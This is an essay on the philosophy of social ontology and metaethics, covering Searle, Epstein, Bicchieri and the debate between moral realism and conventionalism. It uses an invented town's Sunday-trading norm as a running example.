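# Social facts and objective facts in moral and political reasoning

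## What makes a fact social, and what "objective" can mean

A social fact is a fact that holds at least partly because of what the people in a group collectively do, accept or expect. It is a social fact that certain pieces of paper are money, that a country has a president, or that a particular couple is married. The snow near the summit of Mount Everest, by contrast, is there regardless of what any group does or accepts. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral and political facts are more like facts about money or facts about snow. When someone claims that slavery is wrong, or that a government has the right to rule, the claim may concern something as independent of human opinion as the snow. It may concern the practices of a society, as a claim about money does. Or it may concern what people would agree to under suitable conditions, whether or not they ever have.

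The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) traces the dispute back at least to the Greek Sophists of the fifth century BCE, who argued over whether justice, law and language come from nature (*phusis*) or from custom (*nomos*). Much of the trouble comes from the words "social" and "objective". "Social" covers laws, habits, prices and shared opinions, which come about in quite different ways. "Objective" has at least two meanings, and money is objective in one but not the other.

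### Durkheim and Searle

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim wanted a subject matter for sociology that biology and psychology did not already cover. In *What is a Social Fact?*, first published in the 1890s, Durkheim (1982) defined social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside any one individual and can constrain him. Eating and sleeping are not social facts merely because everyone does them and society has an interest in their doing so. A citizen's legal duties, language and currency, by contrast, are already established when he encounters them. Nobody forces him to speak French with his compatriots, but he would fail if he tried to avoid it. Penalties for resistance range from legal punishment to laughter at odd clothes.

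Durkheim argued that everyone in a country can hold a belief without its being a social fact, and that when a social fact is widespread, this is because the group imposes it on its members. He also called social facts objective because he had not prescribed his own duties. The same is true of each person individually, but it does not follow that the duties are independent of people collectively.

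The American philosopher John Searle admired Durkheim's generation but thought it lacked the tools to explain how social facts can exist. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) illustrates the problem with a five-dollar bill in his pocket. The world consists of physical particles in fields of force, and a piece of paper is money only because people believe it is. Searle asks how it can then be a fact, and not just his opinion, that he has a five-dollar bill.

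Searle begins by dividing facts into brute facts and institutional facts. The sun's distance from the earth, ninety-three million miles, is a brute fact. People need a language and a unit of length to state the distance, but it would be the same without either. Institutional facts, such as the fact that someone is president or has won a game of chess, cannot exist without human institutions. Searle uses three concepts to explain how institutional facts arise.

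The simplest is the assignment of function. An object on a workbench has a certain mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it for driving screws, or use it so. Searle carries the point a long way. That the heart pumps blood is a brute fact, he argues, while the statement that pumping is its *function* already reflects the value that we put on survival. (He concedes that many biologists and philosophers of biology disagree.)

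Collective intentionality is the capacity to believe, want or intend something together. Two violinists in an orchestra are playing a symphony together. If a violinist practising alone discovers that someone in the next room happens to be playing the same piece in time with her, the sounds may match, but the two aren't doing anything jointly. Many philosophers have tried to build "we intend" out of "I intend" plus beliefs about what the other person believes, and beliefs about those beliefs. Searle thinks every such attempt fails. He treats "we intend" as a basic form that an individual's thought can take, so he doesn't have to suppose that groups have minds of their own. He reserves the term "social fact" for facts that involve collective intentionality, such as the fact that two people are taking a walk together. The definition at the start of this section is broader because it also includes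 facts that rest only on what people expect of one another.

The last piece is the constitutive rule, which creates the activity it governs. A rule to drive on the right only regulates driving, which could go on without it, but chess could not exist without its rules. According to Searle, constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States (C), for example, any bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued (X) counts as money (Y). People can buy things with these bills because they collectively accept them as money, not because of any physical property of the paper. This acceptance requires no explicit agreement, and Searle allows that money may have evolved without anyone thinking that they were giving a new function to an object.

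### Grounds and anchors

The formula conflates two questions that the philosopher Brian Epstein has since separated. In *Social Objects Without Intentions*, Epstein (2013) asks what makes a particular bill a dollar. One answer is that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it, which Epstein calls the *ground* of the fact. The second question is why being issued by that bureau makes a bill a dollar. On Searle's account, it does so because people in the United States collectively accept a rule to that effect, and their acceptance is the *anchor*. Grounds make a particular social fact hold, and anchors establish the rule that determines what the grounds must be.

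Neither a forged bill nor a banknote from a vanished state is money today, but the reasons differ. The forgery lacks the grounds for being money because it does not satisfy the rule in force. The banknote satisfied its rule, but nobody keeps that rule in place any longer.

Epstein's favourite example is the cowrie shell, one of the most widely used currencies in history. Societies that used cowries did not mint or stamp them, and any shell of the snail *Cypraea moneta* was money. A nineteenth-century West African treasure hunter could therefore have correctly mapped the uncollected money on the seabed, although nobody had ever seen those shells or had any attitude to them. The attitudes and habits that made cowries money were those of people on shore, and they are among the anchors.

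The claim that anchors always consist of collective acceptance is much less certain. Most dollars are entries in bank records, so Searle's rule about printed bills cannot be the whole rule for dollars. Almost no one who uses money could state the actual rule, and monetary economists disagree about it. Epstein also cites an argument by Petri Ylikoski and Pekka Mäkelä that money could keep working in a community where everyone believed the value of coins was a natural property of the metal. In another of his cases, researchers found that pupils at an American high school followed taboos about choosing sexual partners that they had never put into words or even conceived of. Epstein concludes that anchors vary, and his candidates range from explicit agreement to mere regularities of practice.

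Epstein's later paper *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?* (2014) compares older theories with Searle's, using the example of the blue can outside his apartment, which his town treats as a recycling bin. For David Hume, the anchor of the rule that makes the can a recycling bin would be a shared sense of common interest that leads people to act in a common pattern. For the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, it would be people accepting the rule and regularly following it. On all of these theories, the bin itself is made of plastic, not attitudes.

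The case against acceptance as the *only* anchor looks strong, at least for complicated institutions such as modern money. It still leaves a role for people, and Epstein himself thinks the anchors of money very likely include attitudes of some sort. Other philosophers doubt that grounds and anchors are as sharply distinct as he claims. Jonathan Schaffer and Katherine Hawley would treat anchoring as a form of grounding, and Sally Haslanger prefers to think of it as a kind of scaffolding for knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all three nonetheless accept that the distinction is useful in practice.

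For moral questions the practical distinction is enough. Someone who says that the wrongness of an act "depends on society" may mean that society sets the standard of wrongness by accepting it, or that this particular act is wrong partly because of how people react to it. An act that nobody ever discovers could be wrong in the first sense, just as an undiscovered cowrie is money, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong in the second.

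### Conventions and social norms

Many social facts involve only people adjusting their behaviour to one another, with no issuing authority or declared status. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in 1969. A Lewis convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, one in which people chiefly want to match what others do and could match in more than one way. Driving on the left is an example. Nearly everyone does it, everyone expects the rest to do it and prefers to do it given that the rest do, and driving on the right would have worked just as well. Epstein points out that the attitudes in Lewis's account concern the regularity, or the problem it solves. Nobody has to think of it as a convention or accept any rule, so Lewis's account requires much less of people than Searle's does.

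In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms by the expectations and preferences of the people who follow them. A social norm exists when enough people believe that there is a rule for a type of situation and prefer to follow it if they hold certain expectations about others. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, distinguishes two kinds of expectations. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do, while normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. According to Bicchieri's *Habits of the Mind* (2012), a norm does not survive if too few people in a population have these beliefs and preferences.

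Social norms need the extra condition because they often require people to act against their narrow self-interest, whereas a driver has no motive to break a convention that others keep. Suppose two traders can each deal honestly or cheat. Each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both are honest than if both cheat. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A trader who merely expects the other to be honest still has a reason to cheat. Bicchieri proposes that a norm changes the traders' preferences, so that one who expects honesty, and believes that honesty is also expected of him as a duty, prefers to be honest. This turns the dilemma into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, mutual honesty and mutual cheating. If the expectations fail, the traders return to the original game.

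A convention depends on what people expect others to do. A social norm also depends on what people believe others think they should do. People who break a norm risk gossip, open criticism or ostracism, though a norm can exist without any enforcement. Legal rules are social facts too, but they carry formal sanctions.

A norm also differs from what people privately approve of. Bicchieri describes a culture in which bribery is common and tolerated, even though the law forbids it and many people sincerely condemn corruption. An observer who knew that someone in this culture condemned bribery still could not tell whether he would pay a bribe.

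Watching what people do is also not enough to identify a social norm. People brush their teeth in the morning, but most would continue if their neighbours stopped, so the habit is not a norm. Conversely, a norm can influence people who are rarely seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could put them in debt by offering help, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. Bicchieri interprets this behaviour as shaped by norms of reciprocity, even though an observer would almost never have seen anyone reciprocate.

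### Two senses of "objective"

Suppose someone says that a particular British banknote is worth five pounds. Anyone can check this by examining the note or trying to spend it, and a person who insists that it is worth fifty is mistaken. In that respect, the claim is as objective as any in chemistry. Searle calls such claims *epistemically* objective because their truth does not depend on the tastes or attitudes of whoever makes or hears them. He contrasts "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" with "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens", and adds that the difference is one of degree.

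Philosophers who ask whether *morality* is objective are usually asking whether moral facts are *stance-independent*, meaning that they hold whatever any person or group thinks, feels or accepts about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the distinction with a diamond. The diamond is carbon, and would still be carbon if everyone believed otherwise. It is also worth $1,000, but would be worth more if we all thought it was. Its composition is therefore stance-independent and its price is not, although a jeweller can state either with equal confidence.

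Defining the moral sense of "objective" as independence from minds would exclude too much. Whether an act is wrong usually depends on mental things such as the intention behind it or the pain it causes, so under that definition hardly anyone could believe in objective morality. Searle's other use of the word carries the same risk. He calls pains *ontologically* subjective because a pain exists only when someone feels it. But a person's back pain doesn't depend on what onlookers or society think about it, so it depends on a mind without depending on a stance. A moral realist, someone who holds that some moral claims are true and stance-independent, can therefore say that cruelty is wrong because of what its victims feel, while denying that it is wrong because people disapprove of it.

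Social facts are objective in the checkable sense but not in the stance-independent one. A five-pound note would lose its value if everybody stopped believing in it, though not if only one person did. The dependence is even plainer for social norms, which on Bicchieri's account cannot exist unless enough people believe they do. The high-school taboos fit less easily, because they depended on what the pupils did, and presumably on what they felt, but not on any opinion about the taboos, since the pupils had none. Facts of that sort depend more on people's conduct than on their acceptance, so a whole group can be mistaken about some of its own social facts.

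A fact can be real, and not a matter of taste, without being stance-independent. In *Just What is Social Ontology?*, Baker objects to the habit of treating whatever depends on minds as second-class. She argues that robots and works of art could not exist in a world without minds, yet are no less real than the gases that existed in the first minute after the Big Bang. If moral facts depended on human acceptance, people could still know them, and individuals could still be wrong about them, as they can about prices. But showing that a moral claim can be checked against evidence about a society does not show that the claim would remain true if people in that society changed their minds.

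### The town that keeps its shops shut on Sunday

These distinctions come together in an invented town of 100 people, where no law stops shops from opening on Sunday. Seventy people do not mind Sunday opening and thirty do, but eighty believe that most of their neighbours mind. Whenever a shopkeeper opens on a Sunday, people scold her in the street, so the shops stay shut.

What does this town think about Sunday opening? There are at least four things that the question could mean.

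1. *What do individuals privately think?* Most do not mind. A secret ballot would show this, 70 to 30.
2. *What do they believe that others think?* Most believe that the majority minds, and they are wrong. The two groups must overlap heavily: since 70 and 80 add up to 150 in a town of 100, at least 50 people do not mind Sunday opening themselves and also believe that most of their neighbours do.
3. *Which norm is in force?* The one against opening. People expect shops to stay shut, they expect disapproval of anyone who opens, and the scolding bears them out. The ballot result does not alter this as long as nobody knows it.
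4. *Is the norm fair?* None of the figures says. A shopkeeper whose religion already closes her shop on Saturday loses a second day's trade. Shop workers, on the other hand, get a day off that they can spend with their families.

The norm is a social fact that a newcomer could check by asking people what they expect of shopkeepers, or by opening a shop and feeling the pressure directly. It is not stance-independent, because it rests on the townspeople's expectations and would probably weaken if someone posted the result of an honest ballot on the church door. The private attitudes are not a social fact in Durkheim's sense. Even if seventy people each happen not to mind, nothing in their agreement puts pressure on anyone, and adding more such people would not change that.

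The three answers to the main question differ over fairness. If moral facts are facts about a society's practices, the norm in force largely settles whether a shopkeeper does wrong by opening. If moral facts depend on what people would agree to, we need to know what the hundred inhabitants would accept if they were well informed, and in particular if they knew the result of the ballot. For a moral realist, the norm could be unfair even if all hundred sincerely approved of it.

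A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. People now use such models to predict and summarise public opinion. A summary of this town's "view" of Sunday opening could reflect the seventy, the eighty or the scolding, and these three findings would lead to very different advice for a town council.

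## The view that moral facts do not depend on any society's practices

Some philosophers use "moral realism" without requiring that moral facts be stance-independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines a moral realist as someone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Only some accounts also require that moral facts be independent of human practice. By the looser definition, someone who thinks that "stealing is wrong" correctly reports the rules of her society could be a realist.

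On the stricter view, moral facts are stance-independent. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, defines a fact as stance-independent if a full account of what it consists in mentions no attitudes, whether actual ones or ones that people would have in other circumstances. The attitudes of the person being judged can still matter. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) notes in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists agree Hitler would not have been morally depraved if he had valued peace and human rights instead of genocide.

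A realist can accept that social practices are among the grounds of a moral fact. Driving on the right in Britain is wrong because everyone else drives on the left and somebody would get hurt. But she denies that the principle against endangering people depends on anyone accepting it. She can also accept that some values are local. Enoch (2008) points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realists claim only that *some* moral truths are objective.

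Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think that they are natural facts, in the way that water is H2O. Non-naturalists such as Enoch think that they are facts of their own kind. G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument for non-naturalism in 1903. He argued that "good" could not mean anything like "conforms to the rules in force in our society", because one can always sensibly ask whether something that conforms to the rules is really good, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" wonders whether triangles have three sides. Many philosophers no longer find this decisive, because a competent speaker could also wonder whether water is H2O. So the fact that people can question their society's rules does not by itself refute conventionalism, the view that moral facts are facts about a society's practices or agreements. Realists need a case where the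 rules and the moral facts differ.

### A whole society in the wrong

Slavery is the usual example in the argument from moral error. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) notes that Aristotle described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and that the Book of Exodus exempts a master from punishment if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two.

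1. Suppose that a whole society approves of slavery.
2. Slavery is wrong in that society all the same.
3. If a society's approval made a practice right, slavery would be right there.
4. So a society's approval does not make a practice right.

The slaves presumably did not approve, so the first step may not be literally true of any actual society, but it only has to be possible. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step.

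Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, defends that step by comparing moral claims with others. Top hats are out of fashion, but they would not be if we all wore them and thought they were cool. Smoking, however, would cause cancer even if we all thought it harmless. Enoch thinks gender-based discrimination would likewise be just as wrong if everyone approved of it, and he expects his readers to agree. He also borrows a joke from Christine Korsgaard about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child's only reason to avoid spinach is that he dislikes it. But it makes sense, and is not a joke, for a man to be glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century because he would have accepted slavery.

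Enoch claims only that his tests show that moral judgments *aspire* to objectivity. Many religious people would say that their doctrines would be true even if everyone stopped believing them, but this does not make the doctrines true. Someone who thinks that all moral claims are false could accept every result. The tests are a bigger problem for a conventionalist, who holds that ordinary moral claims are often true and are about social practices, because people do not treat those claims the way they treat claims about hats.

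The argument from error counts against treating actual approval as the moral standard, but it does not show that the standard is independent of every attitude. Street notes that antirealists can agree that a moral judgment may be true whether or not anyone makes it. If the truth about a person's reasons depends on what she would judge after bringing all her evaluative judgments into balance with one another, then she and everyone around her could be wrong about those reasons now. Constructivists, who think that morality depends on what people would accept under specified conditions, can likewise say that slaveholding societies were mistaken.

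Conventionalists can reply that slavery was wrong by standards Americans already professed, which is a better reply than insisting that it used to be right. A society's practices include general commitments as well as particular rules, and the two can conflict. American abolitionists could appeal to the Declaration of Independence, which proclaimed that all men are created equal even though the country kept slaves. On this account, the reformers were the people who saw what those standards required. Some of the history that realists cite fits this view, since reformers tend to stay close to what their society already believes. Huemer observes that John Locke argued for toleration between religions but refused it to atheists, on the grounds that an oath could not bind an atheist.

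The realist can answer by imagining a society with no commitment that counts against slavery. Its religion, law and founding documents all rank people by birth, and nobody sees a conflict between this ranking and slavery. The conventionalist has to say that slavery is not wrong there, and that a slave who condemned it would be mistaken. Enoch argues that outsiders would want such a society to change, and members would fight for reform, because it has overlooked something important, and that the conventionalist misses this reason.

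Even where commitments do conflict, a society can restore consistency by giving up either one. Americans could have given up equality instead of slavery. A conventionalist may say that equality was the deeper commitment, but she then needs a way to measure depth, and I see nothing in her theory to guarantee that an honest measurement in South Carolina in 1850 would have favoured equality. Huemer's own explanation of Locke is that culture makes ideas far from the prevailing norms hard to take seriously, even when they are true.

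The conventionalist's reply explains well how reformers persuade people, but it explains much less convincingly what makes them right. She can still accept that slavery would be right in the perfectly consistent slave society, but that implication is a serious drawback of her view.

### What deliberation requires

Enoch has another argument, which does not rely on a verdict about slavery. Someone choosing between two kinds of chocolate asks herself which she likes more. Someone choosing between a standard car and a more expensive hybrid may ask whether human activity affects the climate, and she cannot answer that by consulting her preferences. Enoch says that wondering whether an abortion would be wrong feels much more like asking about the climate than asking which chocolate one likes.

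Enoch (2013), in *Taking morality seriously*, argues that deliberation requires normative truths, meaning truths about what people should do or have reason to do. Worsnip explains that the argument relies on an analogy with science. We are justified in believing in electrons because our best explanations need them, and we could not reasonably stop trying to explain the world. We could not reasonably stop deliberating about what to do either. A person who deliberates is looking for the option she has most reason to choose, which makes sense only if there is something to find. Enoch sees no reason why the needs of explanation can justify a belief but the needs of deliberation cannot.

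One answer is that science has a record of successful predictions and deliberation has nothing comparable. Another is that deliberation may require only a belief in normative truths, whether or not there are any. Enoch replies that scientists, too, directly need only the belief in electrons. But electrons, if they exist, help explain why experiments come out as they do, and it is unclear what normative truths would explain about the success of deliberation.

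Clarke-Doane (2026) raises a different objection in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, a response to a recent book by Timothy Williamson. He argues that knowing what we ought to do, understood as knowing a fact, does not settle what to do. If he is right, we could know all of the realist's facts and still have to decide what to do.

Even if Enoch's argument succeeds, it supports normative truths in general, including the truth that we should care about our own future well-being. Showing that there are moral facts independent of society takes further argument. A visitor who wonders whether to take off her shoes at the door is also looking for an answer that her own preferences don't supply, and local custom supplies it.

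Enoch's book tries to close this gap by arguing that theories which reduce morality to preferences or social attitudes have unacceptable moral consequences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of the book, illustrates the point with two people who find a stray dog. One wants to care for it while they look for its owner, and the other wants to torture it. If they merely had different preferences, they should look for an impartial solution, as they might if they disagreed about where to eat. But the first person plainly should hold firm. A conventionalist can partly explain this by pointing to their society's norm against cruelty, but has more trouble if the two people come from societies with opposite norms about dogs.

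### Whether moral facts explain anything

Gilbert Harman challenged the comparison with electrons in 1977. We believe in electrons partly because they help to explain what we observe. On Harman's view, our experiences, upbringing and culture completely explain our moral beliefs. If so, we would hold the same beliefs whether or not there were any moral facts, so our beliefs are not evidence for such facts.

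Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts explain a good deal. Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, and we have good reason to think he would have acted differently if he had not been depraved. Similarly, people who are neither kind nor considerate are less likely to get others to cooperate with them.

A critic will say that Hitler's hatreds and ambitions fully explain his actions, and that "depravity" merely adds our verdict on them. Sturgeon's claim is strongest if depravity *consists* in such psychological traits, because then the two explanations do not compete, just as "the water boiled" does not compete with an account of molecules. This is a good reply for naturalists, but realists who think that moral facts are of their own kind and cause nothing cannot easily use it.

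Defenders of this view can turn the challenge against their critics, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord about people who think that a belief is justified only if it is sensitive to the truth. If such a person also thinks she is justified in believing that slavery is wrong, she must think that she believes this partly because slavery is wrong. She cannot then say that moral facts explain nothing. The argument does not show how anyone could be sensitive to moral facts, and it does not affect a sceptic who gives up the claim to justified moral beliefs.

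### Disagreement

The variety of moral opinion does not show that there are no moral facts, though people often take it to. Some opinions may simply be wrong, as Enoch says of the ancient Greeks who approved of slavery. The more serious objection is that anyone who thinks there are moral facts for everyone to find must explain why opinions follow cultures and ways of life so closely.

Some realists answer that most moral disputes are about nonmoral questions. For example, people who treat their dead differently may agree that the dead deserve respect but disagree about what happens after death. Enoch accepts that this explains away some moral disagreement but doubts that it explains away all of it. He does not believe that learning about the physiology of pain would lead a Nazi to support human rights.

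Enoch explains moral disagreement mostly by self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger have argued that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, almost everyone has a strong motive not to notice. Mathematicians rarely have so much at stake in whether a conjecture is true, which would explain why they agree more. Enoch adds that it would be astonishing if the American South had thought slavery wrong while the North thought it unobjectionable.

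This is a good explanation of why people would disagree even if there were moral facts, though Enoch admits that it is only a sketch and that the details need empirical work. It also raises a problem for anyone who wants to infer moral facts from people's convictions. If interests distort moral beliefs this much, a realist needs some reason to think that they haven't distorted her own.

### Street's evolutionary dilemma

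Street thinks that realists cannot give such a reason once they take evolution into account. Her premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have stronger obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street claims that selection shaped moral judgments indirectly, by shaping more basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help those who have groomed it. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered moral views would presumably have been different.

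If these pressures have no relation to the realist's independent truths, then forming our values under natural selection would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive at the truth, but only by luck. Street argues that reflection would not correct our values either, because we can test our evaluative judgments only against other evaluative judgments, which came from the same source.

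Suppose instead that there is a relation, and that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with a simpler one. According to the simpler one, a tendency to care for one's children leads to more surviving children whether or not it is true that one ought to care for them, just as a reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface aids survival. The simpler hypothesis explains the same judgments without assuming any independent truths.

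Realists have replied on both sides of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account against the three main objections to it. Enoch looks for a connection that involves no tracking. On his account, evolution favoured creatures who valued cooperation and social bonds, so if these really are valuable, it is no coincidence that evolution pushed us towards the truth. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the realist can accept one side of the dilemma if a single normative claim is true and the other if it is false. On this view, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge. Other philosophers point out that evolution also produced the minds that do abstract physics and mathematics, although our ancestors had no use for either.

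Enoch's reply assumes a moral claim, that cooperation is valuable, and Street could object that selection would have made us believe this whether or not it was true. But no one can assess any source of beliefs without relying on some beliefs about its subject. We check our eyesight partly by looking, for example, though we can also check it by touch and with instruments. Morality offers much less independent confirmation. I think the dilemma leaves realism possible but weakens the case for trusting any particular intuition, especially one that would have benefited our ancestors. Street describes her evolutionary claims as speculative, though she is confident of the outline.

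### The liberal trend in values

Huemer thinks history provides some of the missing confirmation. He calls an outlook "liberal" if it recognises the moral equality of persons, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country now permits slavery by law. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, but about half of all countries were by the time Huemer wrote.

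Genes cannot explain such fast changes. Support for segregation did not decline after the 1960s because its supporters had fewer children. Culture changes quickly enough, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction, on so many issues, for so long. He answers that liberal values are correct and that humans have some capacity to see this. On his account, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They notice an error and persuade others, and the next generation starts from the improved position. For example, once the religious toleration Locke defended had become normal, people could consider extending it to atheists.

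Huemer's account also answers Harman without supposing that injustice causes anything. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is unjust, we should expect people to come to regard it as unjust and then abolish it. The weak point is the assumption that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which the sceptic denies.

The main rival explanation for the changes on Huemer's list is wealth. Scott Alexander's blog dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that one of the two main factors in how values differ between nations correlates strongly with average national wealth. Hanson says this factor explains many of the changes on the list. On his account, it increases as nations grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the factor.

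Huemer had considered a version of this idea. He objected that the rich aristocrats of the past were not liberal, and that evolution had no time to design a gene that makes people liberal in prosperous societies. Neither objection weakens Hanson's explanation much. His correlation holds between nations, and he adds that within a nation the people with these values are not richer on average, so illiberal aristocrats are unsurprising. The explanation also doesn't need a special gene, just as, in an example from one of Alexander's characters, people don't need a gene for taking a plane when speed matters and a bus when money does.

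Alexander also doubts that the trend is as uniform or widely shared as Huemer suggests. European countries spent centuries acquiring colonies before they gave them up, and an observer in 1750 could have concluded that history was moving towards colonialism. India's parliamentary democracy owes something to Britain's, so the two do not count as independent discoveries. The geography of American slavery also has a material explanation, since the South could grow cotton and the North could not. Enoch uses the same contrast to show how interests distort people's view of moral facts, while Alexander uses it to suggest that temptation can explain people's values without moral facts.

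The wealth explanation seems to me better supported than Huemer's, because it predicts when and where values will change as well as the direction. It is still compatible with realism, since perhaps people see moral truths more clearly when they no longer benefit from ignoring them. Wealth would then be the cause, and the realist could still call the result progress. So we should expect roughly the same trend whether or not there are moral facts, which makes it weak evidence either way.

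### What opinion data are worth to a realist

A realist has no reason to ignore what people think. Huemer compares moral beliefs with the belief that the earth is 4.5 billion years old, which most of us hold because our society's experts say so. Relying on local experts would have misled people in most periods of history. It works now because of the methods scientists used to reach the figure. Widespread moral opinion likewise deserves trust only as far as the process that produced it was reliable.

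This suggests treating a survey of moral opinion as testimony. If Enoch is right about self-interest, the views of people who profit from slavery should count for more when they condemn it than when they defend it. A thousand people who copied their view from one newspaper article add little to the original article. The number of people who agree can matter when they judge separately and are each more likely to be right than wrong, but a realist has to argue that these conditions hold. The jury theorem, a result about the reliability of majorities, relies on the same conditions.

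In the town where the shops stay shut on Sunday, seventy of the hundred inhabitants privately do not mind Sunday opening. A realist could take that as some evidence that opening does little harm to anyone, since the inhabitants know their own lives. She would also want to know how many of the seventy work in shops. If seventy inhabitants objected to Sunday opening in next year's ballot, although nothing in the town had changed and nobody had learned anything new, she would have reason to trust both ballots less, but not to think that the norm had become fairer.

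## The view that moral facts are facts about a society's practices

A conventionalist would give little weight to either ballot, because a private opinion is neither a practice nor an agreement. But suppose the shops began to open on Sunday, the scolding stopped, and people came to expect both. On her view, opening would no longer be wrong, even if nobody had learned anything new about its effects.

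Philosophers who hold some version of this view disagree about which social fact matters. It might be the rules people actually follow, an agreement among them, or the rules their society would do best to adopt.

### Hume on property and promises

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) gives the classic account of how a convention can create a duty. He thought that kindness to one's children comes naturally, but that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property, is an "artificial" virtue. People favour their families and friends, goods are scarce, and possessions are easy to take. Everyone does better if people leave each other's possessions alone. So each person does this as long as the others do, much as two men in a boat row in time without having promised each other anything.

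Hume could not base property on a promise, because he thought promises were conventions too. Saying "I promise" would create no obligation among people who had no practice of promising. In his view, people first keep to these practices out of self-interest, and later come to see breaches as morally wrong through sympathy with the public interest. He called such rules artificial but not arbitrary, since no large society could do without them.

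On this account, the convention anchors, in Epstein's sense, the rule that makes a particular taking a theft. But Hume did not treat all of morality this way. A conventionalist about all of morality has to show that the wrongness of torture depends on a practice just as the duty to keep a promise does, and that is much harder to believe.

### Harman's tacit agreement

Gilbert Harman took Hume's idea further in his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended" (published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015). He argues that morality arises when a group reaches a tacit agreement. A group has such an agreement if each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend the same.

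Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison in mind. Similarly, he thinks, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another, and there is no further question of whether it is simply wrong.

Harman applies his relativism only to what he calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought not to have done something. One of his examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else. His employers send him to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to do it, because that would imply that our moral reasons carry weight with him, which they don't. We can still call him a criminal and say that the killing would be terrible.

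For the same reason, Harman thinks it sounds too weak to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews. It seems that the relevant reasons could not have moved Hitler at all. The scale of the crime does not explain why the words sound odd, he argues, because they sound less odd about Stalin if we imagine, charitably, that Stalin agonised over the deaths he caused and thought the alternative was worse.

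So far this shows at most that inner judgments presuppose shared motives, which might come from sympathy instead of an agreement. Harman argues for an agreement from the fact that most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. For example, a doctor may not cut up one patient to save five others with his organs. This would be puzzling if morality came from sympathy, since five deaths are worse than one. But suppose that people with different wealth and power had to bargain over rules. Everyone would gain from a rule against harm. The rich and strong would gain little from a rule requiring everyone to help the needy, because they would have to provide most of the help. The likely compromise is a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

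This explanation is ingenious, and Harman says he is not endorsing the compromise, but there are other explanations. A person can avoid harming anyone on earth by leaving everyone alone, whereas a duty to help everyone in need could take up her whole life. People of equal wealth would therefore also have reason to prefer a weaker duty to help, and a realist could say that the burden itself makes the duty weaker. The asymmetry fits Harman's theory but doesn't give it much support over these rivals.

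Harman's theory handles slavery better than a simple appeal to majority approval would. He describes a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery, although other parts of their moral agreement count against it. A myth that the slaves are less than human might hide the conflict. The owners ought to free their slaves even by the standards of the existing agreement. He then imagines a second society whose agreement contains nothing that counts against slavery. Outsiders can call this society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but they cannot properly say that the owners ought to free their slaves. Harman doubts that such a society could easily exist, because treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary, and people who reason about their principles try to make them less arbitrary.

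Harman can therefore condemn the consistent slave society, unlike the simpler conventionalist of the last section, but he does not explain what makes it unjust. He says he neither affirms nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. That leaves open the judgments his critics care about most, and a realist could accept much of what he says about "ought" while giving her own account of injustice.

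### Limits on what a society can make right

David Copp's society-centred theory, set out in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), covers those judgments as well. Any society needs a moral code if its members are to cooperate and cope with shared problems. According to Copp, a code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it over the alternatives. Its justification therefore depends on how well it would serve the society, and the rules in force may be the wrong ones. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, Copp describes the theory as a relativistic version of moral realism, in the looser sense of "realism" that does not require independence from human practice. He argues that it still allows some things to be wrong without qualification.

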